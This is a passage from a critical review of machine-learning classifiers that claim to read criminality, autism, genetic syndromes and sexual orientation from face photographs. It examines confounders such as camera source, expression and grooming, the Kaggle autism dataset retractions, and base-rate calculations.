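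Jackson and colleagues also investigated how the networks recognised the phones. The best network identified the phone with 94.8% accuracy from a patch of only 32 by 32 pixels, compared with 20% for guessing. After training on the left halves of pictures, ResNet34 identified the phone from the right halves with 99.2% accuracy. Sensor noise can't explain this because its pattern is different in each half. The researchers consider the phones' own image processing the most likely cue.

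Wu and Zhang used AlexNet, which seems less able to use camera traces because it works on smaller images. It still did little better than guessing in the last row.

### Replies to the criticism

Hashemi and Hall acknowledged that the two groups' pictures differed in camera, lighting, angle, distance and resolution. They thought these differences might have "slightly contributed" to the result, and cautioned against assuming that the accuracy would carry over to other pictures. Bowyer and colleagues think it far more likely that the network used only such differences. Neither team measured how much of the 97% accuracy came from these differences, but the claim that they contributed only slightly needed a test.

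Wu and Zhang took more precautions. They matched the overall range of brightness across the pictures and tried to remove compression errors. They also added random noise to hide camera traces and tested classifiers that received only the positions of facial landmarks. In the table, σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

| Classifier | No added noise | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.5% | 82.7% | 76.9% |
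| Support vector machine, all features | 89.0% | 81.0% | 73.1% |
| Support vector machine, landmarks only | 83.0% | 81.5% | 79.3% |

The falls in the first two rows are ambiguous, because noise hides facial detail as well as camera traces. The landmark result is stronger evidence, because compression and sensor noise should hardly move the corner of a mouth and so probably don't explain the whole result. But expression, head position and camera distance also change landmark positions, and Wu and Zhang only partly controlled these.

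Wu and Zhang also gave the photographs random labels. The classifiers then averaged 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result was not due to memorising a small collection. That inference is reasonable, but random labels also break the link between label and source, so the test can't detect confounding. Liu and He found the same contrast: their network easily recognised real collections but could not tell apart new pictures from three random parts of one collection.

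*Criminal machine learning*, a case study from the Calling Bullshit university course on misleading claims, proposes smiling as a simpler explanation. Wu and Zhang had identified three measurements that differed between the groups, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The last column estimates how well each measurement alone would separate the groups, calculated from the published averages and variances and assuming the measurements follow bell curves.

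| Measurement | Criminals, average | Non-criminals, average | Estimated AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle from the tip of the nose to the mouth corners | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Curvature of the upper lip | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Distance between the inner eye corners | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.55 |

A smile spreads the corners of the mouth, which widens the angle, and straightens the upper lip. Both changes match how the non-criminals' faces differed from the criminals'. In the six sample photographs that Wu and Zhang printed, the three criminals are frowning or scowling and the three non-criminals are smiling faintly, according to Calling Bullshit. Six photographs are too few to represent all 1,856, although the average faces that Wu and Zhang generated seem to show the same difference. Smiling doesn't explain the difference in the distance between the eyes, which was the smallest effect.

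Wu and Zhang replied that they had controlled for smiles, but not for subtler differences such as how relaxed or strained a face looked. Their Chinese students and colleagues saw the non-criminals as more relaxed, but not as smiling. Even if those viewers are right, a relaxed mouth is a presentation cue, not part of the shape of the face. The relaxed look could also come from the setting, since companies such as estate agents and law firms had taken most of the non-criminals' photographs for their websites, while the criminals' photographs were government-issued.

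Wu and Zhang also conceded that they could not control for socioeconomic status, and expected accuracy to fall if they did.

### The 4.39% calculation

Some press reports treated the 89% as the chance that a man whom the classifier flags is a criminal. Wu and Zhang corrected this with Bayes' rule:

P(C | +) = P(+ | C) P(C) / [P(+ | C) P(C) + P(+ | N) (1 − P(C))]

C means criminal, N means non-criminal and + means that the classifier labels the man a criminal. The calculation uses 0.89 for P(+ | C), the share of criminals the classifier flags, and 0.07 for P(+ | N), the share of non-criminals it flags. P(C), the share of criminals in the population, is set to China's crime rate, 0.0036.

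Among 100,000 men, these figures give 360 criminals and 99,640 others. The classifier flags 320 of the criminals and 6,975 of the others, so the share of flagged men who are criminals is

320 / (320 + 6,975) = 4.39%

The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are rough. The 89% seems to be the network's overall accuracy, not the share of criminals it flagged. If the network flagged 7% of non-criminals and was right 89.5% of the time overall, it must have flagged about 84% of criminals, which lowers the answer to 4.2%. The crime rate affects the answer more. If 1% of adult men counted as criminals, the answer would be 11.4%.

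This calculation shows that the classifier would be a poor way to screen the public even if it worked as reported, and Wu and Zhang oppose any practical use of it. The calculation doesn't resolve the objection about confounding. If the reported accuracy were real, a flagged man would be about 12 times as likely as average to be a criminal, which would be a remarkable finding. But if the classifier responded only to the source of a photograph, it would flag criminals and non-criminals equally often among photographs from one source, and a flagged man's chance of being a criminal would remain at the average of 0.36%.

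### Whether a face could show criminality

Bowyer and colleagues make a separate argument that applies even if one camera took all the photographs. They imagine five pictures of one person: before he has ever thought of crime, after he decides to commit one, after he commits it, in prison, and after his release. A researcher must decide which pictures to label "criminal". Labeling all five assumes that people are born criminals and that their faces show it. Starting the label at the second picture assumes that intent changes the face, and starting it at the fourth assumes that a conviction does.

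The label also depends on the law. Recreational marijuana use is a crime in some US states but not in others, and marital rape became a crime at different times in different states. In Hashemi and Hall's collection, "criminal" meant only that the police had taken a mugshot, which in the United States happens on arrest, before any conviction. Wu and Zhang later called their own use of convictions as ground truth "a serious oversight".

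This is a strong argument against a facial mark of criminality, but it doesn't rule out every statistical association between faces and convictions. Young men are convicted more often than old women, so a classifier that estimated age and sex could predict convictions better than chance without detecting anything criminal in a face.

Bowyer and colleagues suggest two fairer tests for researchers who remain unconvinced. One would compare identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record, and the other would compare similar-looking people cropped from the same group photograph. Twins share most of their facial shape, so a classifier that told them apart would probably be using expression, grooming or the effects of their different lives. The group photographs would control for camera and lighting, but not for clothes, hair or income.

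Researchers have already tested whether people can distinguish criminals from non-criminals in photographs. An earlier Cornell University study found that they sometimes could, but it combined mugshots with pictures of students on campus. A later Cornell study, C. E. Royer's *Convictable faces* (2018), used photographs of both groups from the same source. Bowyer and colleagues report that people still did slightly better than guessing, and that the study concluded that context outside the face was probably an important influence.

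Even if a classifier sorts such photographs accurately, it might be detecting who gets convicted rather than who commits crimes. Calling Bullshit cites research suggesting that juries convict unattractive defendants more often. If judges in China have a similar bias, a classifier trained on photographs of convicted people could learn which faces make conviction more likely.

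## Classifiers said to detect autism, and those that recognise genetic syndromes

Police records supported most of the "criminal" labels in the criminality studies, but no comparable records support the labels in a collection of children's photographs that many researchers have used to train autism classifiers. Gerald Piosenka, a retired engineer, assembled the collection in 2019 and uploaded it to Kaggle, a Google-owned website for sharing machine-learning data. He labelled half of the children autistic and the other half not autistic.

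### Where the photographs came from

Piosenka said he downloaded the pictures from "websites devoted to the subject of autism", as quoted in The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks*. The non-autistic half came from across the internet, says Tim Kersjes, head of research integrity at the publisher Springer Nature, in Medical Brief's *Why dozens of autism publications were retracted* (2026). *Diagnosis of Autism in Children using Facial Analysis and Deep Learning* (Beary, Hadsell and colleagues, 2020) lists the sources as Facebook groups and Google Images searches. After cropping, the face filled most of each picture.

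The first version had 3,014 pictures, some of them duplicates. Lu and Perkowski (2021), in *Deep Learning Approach for Screening Autism Spectrum Disorder in Children*, used a later version of 2,936, without the pictures that were obviously wrong. Another Kaggle user enlarged the collection to 3,374, according to Smut Clyde (2026), in *Burt! This bloke won't Kaggle!*

Dorothy Bishop, a developmental neuropsychologist at the University of Oxford, told The Transmitter that nobody can confirm whether any of the children has autism without identifying them. For example, a child pictured on an autism website could be an autistic child's sister.

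Some of the labels are almost certainly wrong. About 1 in 59 American children had an autism diagnosis at the time, so a random sample of 1,507 "non-autistic" children would include about 26 autistic ones. Suppose that 10% of the "autistic" half, or 151 children, were not autistic (an invented figure). A perfect detector of autism would then fail to match 177 of the 3,014 labels and score 94.1%. To score 98%, a classifier would have to match many of the wrong labels, which it could only do by using some feature of the pictures that differs between the websites they came from.

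Head angle, lighting and expression vary from picture to picture, which Bishop says would make any real facial difference much harder to detect. That is true if the variation is the same in both halves of the dataset. But if one half has more smiles or more bright studio portraits, a classifier can use that difference to predict the label.

### Reported accuracies

Beary and colleagues trained MobileNet, a compact neural network, on the first version of the collection. It correctly classified 265 of the 280 test pictures (94.6%). They proposed that doctors could diagnose autism effectively from a picture alone. Other papers that used the collection reported accuracies of about 88% or higher. One in *Scientific Reports* claimed 98.2%, according to *When Machines Learn to See Autism, What They See Is a Problem*, a critical blog post by Autism Answers Back.

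Beary and colleagues acknowledge that some pictures appeared in both the training and test sets, which probably raised their score. Duplicates can't explain most of it, though, because even if a fifth of the test pictures were duplicates and the network got all of those right, it must still have been right about 93% of the others. The researchers also mention "improper age ranges" and say a better collection would have similar ages in both groups, so age may be a confounder.

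Autism could in principle involve a real facial difference, because a fetus's face and brain develop at around the same time and differences in one might accompany differences in the other. Gail Alvares of the Kids Research Institute Australia calls this a valid line of research, although she and Bishop both say that doctors cannot use facial features to diagnose autism. Beary and colleagues cite a University of Missouri study that found autistic children had a broader upper face, wider-set eyes and a shorter middle of the face.

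An average difference between groups is much weaker than what these classifiers would need. If a classifier's scores follow a bell curve in each of two equally large groups, its best possible accuracy is

accuracy = Φ(d/2)

Here d and Φ mean the same as in the earlier formula for the AUC. An accuracy of 94.6% requires a difference between the groups of about 3.2 standard deviations. The gender classifier that Meister and colleagues trained on whole photographs had an AUC of 0.93, which corresponds to a difference of about 2.1 standard deviations. If the autism classifiers used facial shape alone, the faces of autistic and non-autistic children would have to be easier to tell apart than men and women are in everyday photographs.

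### The retractions

Springer Nature came across the collection in 2025 while investigating two papers. One contained "tortured phrases", odd substitutes for standard terms that can be a sign of machine-written text. The publisher concluded that the collection was unreliable and that Piosenka had gathered the pictures without ethical approval or consent. It then searched its publications and decided to retract 38 papers, conference proceedings and book chapters. For all but one, it also decided to remove the text, leaving only the retraction note and details such as the title.

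The Transmitter found at least 90 publications that cite a version of the collection, 25 of them in journals of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* (Dominy, 2026) dates that report to 8 December 2025. The table also lists later steps, up to late October 2026. An expression of concern warns readers about a paper without withdrawing it.

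| Publisher | Retractions | Other steps |
|---|---|---|
| Springer Nature | 38, nearly all complete by March 2026 | Alerted other publishers |
| Wiley | 3 (two in 2023, one in August 2026) | |
| PLOS | 2 (December 2025) | |
| MDPI | 2 (October 2026) | |
| Frontiers | 1 (May 2026) | |
| IEEE | | 25 expressions of concern |
| Elsevier | Some, number not reported | Expression of concern about a paper in *Heliyon* |

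There are 46 numbered retractions, but the true total is probably higher because at least three other notices may concern the same pictures. One is *Removal notice to “Leveraging hybrid model of ConvNextBase and LightGBM”* (Bidwe, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), which withdraws an Elsevier paper on eye movements. Another is a *Retraction* (2026) in *Frontiers in Robotics and AI*, for a paper on robot-assisted therapy.

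Medical Brief reported that dozens of papers from other publishers still had no notice in March 2026. Wiley had retracted its first two papers in an unrelated investigation, so a retraction does not always mean that the publisher examined the pictures.

The collection has also been hard to withdraw. Kaggle removed it in 2022 for breaking the site's terms, and Piosenka put the files on Google Drive. Copies made by other users stayed on Kaggle until The Transmitter asked Google about them. *AI-driven neuroanalytic modeling for mental health*, published in June 2026, again used 2,936 pictures of autistic and non-autistic children. It acknowledges that the collection has no information about the children's ages, sex or ethnicity, or about cameras and lighting.

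### What the publishers objected to

The retraction notices give two main grounds: unverified diagnoses and missing consent. According to the *RETRACTION* (2026) of a paper by Ahmad, Rashid and colleagues, the pictures had no documented clinical history, and the paper showed images of minors without consent. A *Retraction* (2026) in *Frontiers in Psychology* gives similar reasons, as do two notices from MDPI's *Brain Sciences*: *RETRACTED* (2026), on a paper by Akter, Ali and colleagues, and *RETRACTED* (2026), on one by Mujeeb Rahman and Subashini.

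Many of the researchers disagreed. According to the *PLOS One* editors' *Retraction* (2025) of one of the two PLOS papers, its researchers said they had used the Kaggle pictures in good faith and followed what they considered standard practice in computer science. According to the other paper's *Retraction* (2025), four of its six authors also objected, and the other two did not respond directly or could not be reached.

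None of these notices says that a classifier used lighting, background or another shortcut. The Frontiers Editorial Office's *Retraction* (2023) of a later paper from Beary and colleagues' team comes closest. It says the study's design did not justify the conclusions, but not which part of the design was at fault.

Consent and shortcuts are separate problems. Even if every family had consented, a classifier could still learn which website a picture came from, and one that used only the face would still have been trained on pictures collected without permission. Unverified labels affect the result more directly, because an accuracy of 95% then means that the classifier matched Piosenka's sorting for 95% of the pictures, and that sorting may differ from the diagnoses.

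### Tests on other children

Shortcut learning is a likely explanation for the high scores, because the label correlates with the type of image source, as it did in the criminality studies. The individual traces of the source are probably less uniform here than in Hashemi and Hall's mugshots, because many parents and photographers took the children's pictures.

Two research teams trained networks on the Kaggle pictures and tested them on children from elsewhere. Lu and Perkowski used 1,122 pictures of East Asian children, half of them autistic. The autistic children had clinical diagnoses and attended the Elim Autism Rehabilitation Center in Shandong, China, while the others attended kindergartens and elementary schools. The Kaggle-trained network labelled 98 of 113 test pictures of non-autistic children as autistic (87%). It made the same error on 26 of 141 pictures (18%) from the Kaggle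 collection itself.

Lu and Perkowski attribute the failure to race. About 89% of the children in the Kaggle collection are White, and only 32 pictures show children who look East Asian. Even in that collection's test set, the network mislabelled six of the eight non-autistic Black children. Their explanation is plausible, but the pictures from China were also taken with different cameras and in different settings. Testing the network on non-autistic White children from a similar school would help separate the two causes.

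For *Artificial Intelligence‐Based Approaches for Autism Screening Using Facial Images*, Mohammadi, Rezaei‐Hachesu and colleagues (2026) filmed children aged two to six in Iran. They trained two kinds of network, some on Kaggle pictures alone and others on Kaggle pictures plus 44 pictures of local children. They then tested each network on other local children, before and after adapting it with a further group of local pictures. No child appeared in more than one group.

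| Network and first training set | Correct before adaptation | Correct after adaptation | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B2, Kaggle only | 8 of 19 | 13 of 19 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| ResNet50, Kaggle only | 13 of 19 | 17 of 19 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| EfficientNet-B2, Kaggle and local | 10 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| ResNet50, Kaggle and local | 8 of 14 | 12 of 14 | 0.56 | 0.96 |

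The test groups are very small. Tossing a coin for each of 19 children would give at least 13 right answers about one time in twelve, so before adaptation neither Kaggle-trained network clearly did better than guessing. But the results don't rule out a modest real signal.

Differences in where the children were filmed could also explain the improvement after adaptation. Mohammadi and colleagues filmed every child with the same phone model, from about a metre away and at eye level, which controls for several cues from the camera and its position. But they filmed the autistic children in an autism clinic and the others in a kindergarten. A network could learn the light or the walls of the two places from the local training pictures and recognise them in the test pictures. Boys also made up 81% of the autistic group and 55% of the other, so calling every boy autistic and every girl non-autistic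 would be right for 62% of the 92 children.

A shortcut could explain a poor score on new children, but so could unfamiliar faces, bad labels or a different camera. Neither team trained a classifier on backgrounds alone or covered the faces, so their experiments do not show which cue the Kaggle-trained networks used. A researcher could cover everything between the forehead and the chin, retrain the network and see how far its accuracy falls.

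### Verified labels can still mislead

Lu and Perkowski's other result shows why a verified diagnosis is not enough. They trained a network on the pictures from China and reached 95% accuracy, which they took as support for facial differences in autism. The autistic children had diagnoses, but their pictures all came from one rehabilitation centre and the other children's came from schools, so the source of a picture again predicted its label perfectly.

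A label can also depend on the same information as the prediction. In a separate experiment, Mohammadi and colleagues gave a logistic regression seven yes-or-no answers from clinical records about whether a child met standard criteria for autism. Its predictions matched the psychiatrist's diagnosis in 248 of 268 cases (92.5%). The diagnosis and the seven answers came from related assessments, so, as the researchers point out, this does not show that the model could replace a psychiatrist.

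### Syndromes that change the face

Some genetic conditions change the shape of the face. In Down syndrome, an extra copy of chromosome 21 affects how the face grows, and doctors have long treated features such as upward-slanting eyes as a reason to order a genetic test. The test examines the chromosomes, so its result does not depend on how the patient was photographed.

DeepGestalt is a program that suggests possible syndromes from a photograph. Gurovich, Hanani and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying facial phenotypes of genetic disorders using deep learning*, describe how it works:

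1. The program detects the face, locates its landmarks and aligns it, as a recognition system does.
2. It cuts the aligned face into regions, such as the area around the eyes.
3. A separate neural network examines each region and gives every syndrome a probability.
4. The program combines the results from all the regions and ranks the syndromes.

The networks learned from more than 17,000 pictures of patients, covering more than 200 syndromes, that doctors had contributed through an online service. In a test on 502 other pictures, the program's first ten suggestions included the correct syndrome 91% of the time. Ten syndromes picked at random from 200 would include it only 5% of the time, although always listing the ten most common syndromes would do better.

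This top-ten accuracy is not comparable with the 95% claimed for autism, because every patient in the test had a syndrome and the program only had to identify which one. In *Efficiency of Computer-Aided Facial Phenotyping*, Pantel, Hajjir and colleagues (2020) tested DeepGestalt on the harder task of telling people with a syndrome from people without one. They used 323 pictures of patients with 17 syndromes and 323 matched pictures of people without a syndrome. DeepGestalt again listed the correct syndrome in its top ten for 91% of the patients, but its highest score for each picture separated the two groups with an AUC of only 0.72. A second classifier, trained on all of DeepGestalt's scores, raised this to 0.89. DeepGestalt always produces a ranked list, so a doctor who uploads a picture of a healthy child still receives suggestions.

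### Matching patients with one another

DeepGestalt can only suggest syndromes in its training set, which is a problem for conditions with only a handful of known patients. Hsieh, Bar-Haim and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *GestaltMatcher facilitates rare disease matching using facial phenotype descriptors*. Their program aligns the face, converts it into an embedding, and ranks patients with known diagnoses by how close their embeddings are to it.

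Suppose a new patient's embedding is 0.20 away from that of a patient with syndrome A, 0.35 from that of one with syndrome B and 0.60 from that of one with syndrome C. The program ranks the syndromes A, B, C. If doctors identify a new syndrome D, they can add one patient's embedding without retraining the network. Hsieh and colleagues used photographs of 17,560 patients with 1,115 disorders, and showed that the program could match patients with the same disorder even when it had not been trained on that disorder.

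Doctors combine such a list with genetic data. Sequencing a patient's genes usually turns up many variants that might be harmful, and the patient's face can help doctors decide which to examine first. *Next-generation phenotyping integrated in a national framework for patients with ultrarare disorders* (Schmidt, Danyel and colleagues, 2024) evaluated this in a German study of 1,577 patients. Genetic analysis led to a diagnosis in 32% of them. Among the patients who agreed to have their photographs analysed, adding GestaltMatcher to clinical features and genetic scores made ranking the variants more efficient. Because the program does not make the diagnosis by itself, the likely harm if lighting misleads it is that the right variant moves down the list.

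### What a known cause leaves open

A known genetic mechanism makes it credible that a program is responding to the face, but does not prove that it uses only the face. Pictures of common syndromes come from many clinics, so a program is unlikely to recognise a syndrome from one camera or room. The risk is greater for rare disorders. Hsieh and colleagues' collection averages about 16 patients per disorder, and several of those could come from one clinic or even one family. A program might then match two patients because they had the same photographer or because they are cousins.

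Accuracy also varies with ancestry. Before the 2019 paper appeared, Lumaka, Cosemans and colleagues (2017), in *Facial dysmorphism is influenced by ethnic background of the patient and of the evaluator*, tested Face2Gene, the online service through which doctors use DeepGestalt. It recognised Down syndrome in 80% of Belgian children but only 37% of Congolese children. Further training on pictures of African children raised the Congolese figure to 95%. Both groups had the same diagnosis with the same genetic cause, so the initial gap was due to the faces used to train the software, and perhaps also to differences in how the two groups were photographed.

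Doctors also make some diagnoses partly from the patient's appearance. A program trained on those labels learns to reproduce the doctors' judgements, including their mistakes, as the checklist formula did with the psychiatrist's. A fairer comparison would use patients photographed at one clinic, with one camera, before genetic tests showed which of them had a syndrome, so that the photographer would not know either.

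## Classifiers of sexual orientation from dating photographs

No test can confirm a person's sexual orientation the way a chromosome test can confirm Down syndrome, so researchers rely on what people say about themselves. Dating websites provide both photographs and labels, because users post pictures and state which gender they are looking for. These labels are more trustworthy than those in the autism collection, but the pictures are harder to interpret because people choose them to attract the partner they want.

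The best-known study of this kind, *Deep Neural Networks Are More Accurate Than Humans at Detecting Sexual Orientation* (Wang and Kosinski, 2017), used 35,326 photographs from an American dating website. The pictures showed nearly 8,000 men and nearly 7,000 women, all white, with about equal numbers of gay and straight people.

### Embeddings and landmark distances

Their main classifier ran each cropped face through the face-recognition network VGGFace. A standard technique reduced the network's output to fewer numbers, and a logistic regression used these to predict whether the person was gay. They trained separate classifiers for men and women.

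A second classifier used only landmarks. The commercial program Face++ located 83 points on each face: 19 on the contour, 18 on the mouth, 16 on the eyebrows, 20 on the eyes and 10 on the nose. Wang and Kosinski measured the distance between each pair of points on the same feature and divided it by the distance between the pupils.

For the nose, this gives 10 × 9 = 90 distances, but only 45 are distinct, because the distance from A to B is the same as from B to A. The five features have 679 distinct distances in total. The duplicates are harmless but add no information about the face.

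| Input | Pictures per person | AUC, men | AUC, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Embedding | 5 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| All landmarks | 5 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Face contour only | 5 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

Averaging five pictures does not reduce the effect of a permanent beard or a habit of holding the phone high.

### The case for a facial signal

In *Author Note*, a reply to critics last updated in 2022, Kosinski and Wang give several reasons to think that the classifier used the face itself. One, they argue, is that the network they chose, VGGFace, learned to recognise the same person in different pictures and therefore relies mainly on fixed features.

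That training reduces the influence of lighting and pose but doesn't remove it, as Hill and colleagues found with another network. According to *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Tom White of Victoria University in New Zealand trained a classifier on VGGFace's output to distinguish happy faces from neutral ones, and it was right 92% of the time. Another classifier identified without error which faces in 576 pictures were turned to the right. A logistic regression predicting sexual orientation could use the same information.

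Wang and Kosinski also tested which parts of the picture affected the classifier's output. They covered one 7-by-7-pixel square at a time and recorded how much the output changed. On the resulting heat maps, the face was red, indicating a large effect, and the background was blue, indicating a small one.

A picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 1,024 such squares, so this test can hardly reveal a cue that is spread over the whole picture. Suppose a classifier uses only average brightness, which is 140 for gay men's pictures and 130 for straight men's. Painting a square of brightness 140 black lowers the average by 140/1,024, or 0.14. That is only 1.4% of the difference between the groups, and about the same wherever the square is. Glasses cover far fewer squares, so hiding part of them could have a much larger effect.

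The blue background therefore doesn't rule out brightness, a colour filter or compression. The red face is ambiguous too, because eyeshadow, a beard and a smile are all on the face. Evening out the brightness of every picture and retraining the classifier would be a better test of whether the classifier relies on brightness.

### Can grooming change the contour?

The landmark results are stronger evidence, since that classifier received no pixels. Wang and Kosinski emphasize the contour because the outline of a face is hard to change. In their reply, they agree that gay and straight people differ in grooming, but point out that the contour alone gave over 70% for men and over 60% for women.

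A beard, a smile, a lowered chin or a different camera distance can shift the landmarks along the outline of a face without changing the shape of the jaw. In the invented example with cameras at 1 metre and 1.5 metres, a single cheekbone ratio gave an AUC of 0.61 for people with identical faces, close to the women's contour result of 0.63.

That comparison shows that a modest score from landmarks is possible without any difference in bone, though it doesn't show that gay and straight women stood at different distances from the camera. Wang and Kosinski therefore needed to measure influences such as camera distance before attributing the score to morphology.

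### Human judges

Wang and Kosinski asked people to judge the same photographs. The judges' AUC was 0.61 for men and 0.54 for women, well below the classifier's. Wang and Kosinski say that people did no worse in earlier studies with standardised laboratory pictures, and conclude that the dating photographs were not especially revealing, at least to humans.

Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell interpret the earlier research differently, citing several studies in which people did no better than chance at judging sexual orientation once the researchers controlled pose, lighting, glasses and make-up. In another study, people identified gay men with about 58% accuracy from pictures the men had posted on Facebook, but only 52% from pictures posted by their friends. The drop suggests that some of the signal comes from how the men chose their own pictures, although friends' pictures may also be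 less clear.

Results vary between collections of photographs even when researchers exclude the most obvious cues. *The Roles of Featural and Configural Face Processing in Snap Judgments* reports an experiment by Tabak and Zayas in which 24 students judged the sexual orientation of faces without glasses or jewellery, each shown for 50 milliseconds. The students scored 0.64 for women's faces and 0.57 for men's, where guessing gives 0.5. Wang and Kosinski's judges instead found men easier to judge.

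Human judges may also score poorly even when the cues are visible. Calling Bullshit's *Machine learning about sexual orientation?* (2017) points out that the judges had no training, while the classifier had thousands of labelled examples. A judge may notice a baseball cap, glasses and sideburns without knowing how much weight to give each.

With the right weights, five independent cues that each give an AUC of 0.64 can together give 0.79. A classifier could therefore outperform people even if it used only cues that everybody can see.

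### Prenatal hormones and average faces

Wang and Kosinski proposed the prenatal hormone theory as an explanation. It attributes same-sex attraction to too little exposure to androgens (male hormones) before birth in males and too much in females. Androgens also affect facial growth, so the theory predicts that gay men will have narrower jaws and longer noses than straight men, and that lesbians will have larger jaws than straight women. Average faces from the study showed these differences.

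They made these averages using only the 100 faces that the classifier rated most likely to be gay and the 100 it rated least likely. Calling Bullshit notes that this exaggerates the differences. It suggests dividing all the photographs into two random groups, training a classifier to separate them, and averaging its most confident cases in the same way. If those averages also looked different, the original ones would mean little. This control would detect patterns that arise by chance but, like Wu and Zhang's random labels, would not detect a confounder such as camera angle.

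Wang and Kosinski also measured "facial femininity". According to *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, they used the probability that a face was female, as estimated by a separate network trained to distinguish men from women. But a gender classifier can use lipstick, and it may also use a smile or camera angle, so a higher score for gay men is not a measurement of their jaw shape.

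Kosinski and Wang originally claimed that their results strongly supported the hormone theory. In a later reply, they say that the study was not designed to test the theory, and that the results' agreement with it is instead evidence that the classifier is valid. Both arguments require independent evidence that the classifier measured face shape. Calling Bullshit adds that even a real difference in face shape could have other causes, including genes, diet and exercise.

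### Camera angle, glasses and make-up

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues explain the same average faces by how people present themselves. They suggest that straight men tend to hold the camera slightly below their face, which makes the chin look larger and the nose and forehead smaller. They think straight women tend to hold it above, while gay men and lesbians hold it level.

| Difference in the average faces | Hormonal explanation | Alternative |
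|---|---|---|
| Straight men have larger jaws and shorter noses | More androgens before birth | Camera held lower |
| Straight men have more facial hair | Gay men's hair grows more sparsely | Fashion |
| Straight men have darker faces | Testosterone darkens skin | Outdoor work, or photo filters used by gay men |

The essay's evidence for the camera angle is indirect. Nostrils are easier to see from below. They are more prominent in the average straight man than in the average gay man, and in the average lesbian than in the average straight woman. Eyebrow shape fits this pattern, but nobody measured the camera angle of each photograph for the essay.

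In an online survey of 8,000 Americans with 77 yes-or-no questions, lesbians reported wearing eyeshadow much less often than straight women, and gay men and lesbians reported wearing glasses more often than straight people. Straight men were 35% more likely than gay men to have a beard, goatee or moustache, and among men under 31 they were 75% more likely. Gay men in their 40s had as much facial hair as straight men, which fits changing fashions better than a lifelong effect of hormones.

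The researchers then used only survey answers to try to pick out the lesbian in pairs of one lesbian and one straight woman. Eyeshadow use alone gave 63% accuracy. Adding six questions about make-up, lipstick, hair length, glasses and outdoor work raised accuracy to 70%, close to the 71% from photographs. Height, which is not a matter of presentation, gave only 51%.

These results show that presentation could account for a score as high as the classifier achieved on photographs of women. They don't establish that it did, because the survey respondents were not the people in the dating pictures. The essay gives no such figure for men, for whom the photo classifier was more accurate.

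Gelman, Mattson and Simpson suggested the photo filters in the table. In their 2018 paper, *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, they accept the classification results but object to treating the face as free of social signals. People on a dating site want others to know their orientation and may show it through their expression.

Wang and Kosinski also tested their classifier on about 900 gay men from Facebook and report similar accuracy. Gelman and colleagues note that these men had liked at least two pages such as "I love being gay". They were therefore open about their orientation, and they had again posted the pictures themselves. The classifier probably didn't depend on something specific to one dating website, but it may still have used differences in how the men presented themselves.

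The *Author Note* does not answer the camera-angle explanation. Kosinski and Wang reply that even if grooming explains everything, the threat to privacy remains, because many people make grooming choices unconsciously. That is right for pictures people post of themselves. But Kosinski and Wang also warn about government databases and security cameras, where it matters which cues the classifier uses. Passport photographs exclude smiles and selfie angles, so a classifier that depended on them could fail.

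### Accuracy when few people are gay

In the general population, where far fewer people are gay than straight, most of the people such a classifier flags as gay could be straight, just as most of the men flagged in Wu and Zhang's calculation were not criminals. Gelman and colleagues calculate that if 4% of people are gay and the classifier correctly identifies 90% of gay people and 90% of straight people, only 27% of those it flags as gay are gay.

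With a stricter cut-off, a larger share of the men the classifier labels as gay are gay. Kosinski and Wang give an example of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, with an AUC of 0.91. Forty-seven of the 100 men with the highest scores are gay, as are 23 of the top 30 and nine of the top 10. At the strictest cut-off, the classifier would miss most gay men but could still expose a few with high confidence. The example assumes that the classifier has five pictures of each man and is as accurate on the general public as on users of the dating site.

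### Leuner's replication

In *A Replication Study*, a master's thesis at the University of Pretoria, Leuner (2018) repeated the work with 20,910 photographs of people aged 18 to 35 from several countries. He rebuilt the embedding and landmark classifiers and added one that used only very small, blurred pictures.

| Input | Men, one picture | Women, one picture | Men, three pictures | Women, three pictures |
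|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Landmarks | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 5 × 5 pixels | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.82 |

All the classifiers did better than guessing, so Wang and Kosinski's basic finding holds for more than one set of photographs. The sizes of the scores are less certain, for three reasons.

Leuner collected photographs from three dating websites, one open to everyone, one only for gay men and one only for gay women. All the downloaded photographs of straight people came from the general site, while 90% of those of gay men and 93% of those of gay women came from the specialised sites. Leuner mentions that a website's own compression might leave a trace in its photographs.

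If his final collection had the same proportions, a classifier that identified each photograph's website perfectly would have an AUC of about 0.95. His classifiers scored much lower, so they cannot have identified the website reliably, but a weak signal from it could still have raised their scores. The general site also had 11,030 photographs of gay men and 5,951 of gay women before filtering. Comparing photographs within that site alone would have removed this confounder. Wang and Kosinski's main collection avoided it because all the photographs came from one website.

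Having several pictures of the same person could also have raised the scores. Leuner describes dividing the photographs at random into 20 parts, training on 19 and testing on the other, but doesn't mention keeping each person's pictures in the same part. If they were split up, the classifier could sometimes have recognised someone from training, as Shamir's did using patches of background. This would matter most in the columns for three pictures, because a tested person's other pictures would usually be in the training set.

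The third problem would make the scores too low. Leuner's description suggests that he may have converted every score into a "gay" or "straight" label before calculating the AUC. If so, he measured the share of correct labels, and the actual AUCs for one embedding per person would be about 0.75 for men and 0.85 for women, assuming the scores followed bell curves. His scores therefore can't be usefully compared with Wang and Kosinski's to two decimal places.

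### Twenty-five coloured squares

For the third classifier, Leuner shrank each cropped photograph to 5 by 5 pixels. This left 25 colours, each with a red, green and blue value, or 75 numbers. No eye, nose or mouth is recognisable at this size. The classifier still did about as well as the one that used landmark distances.

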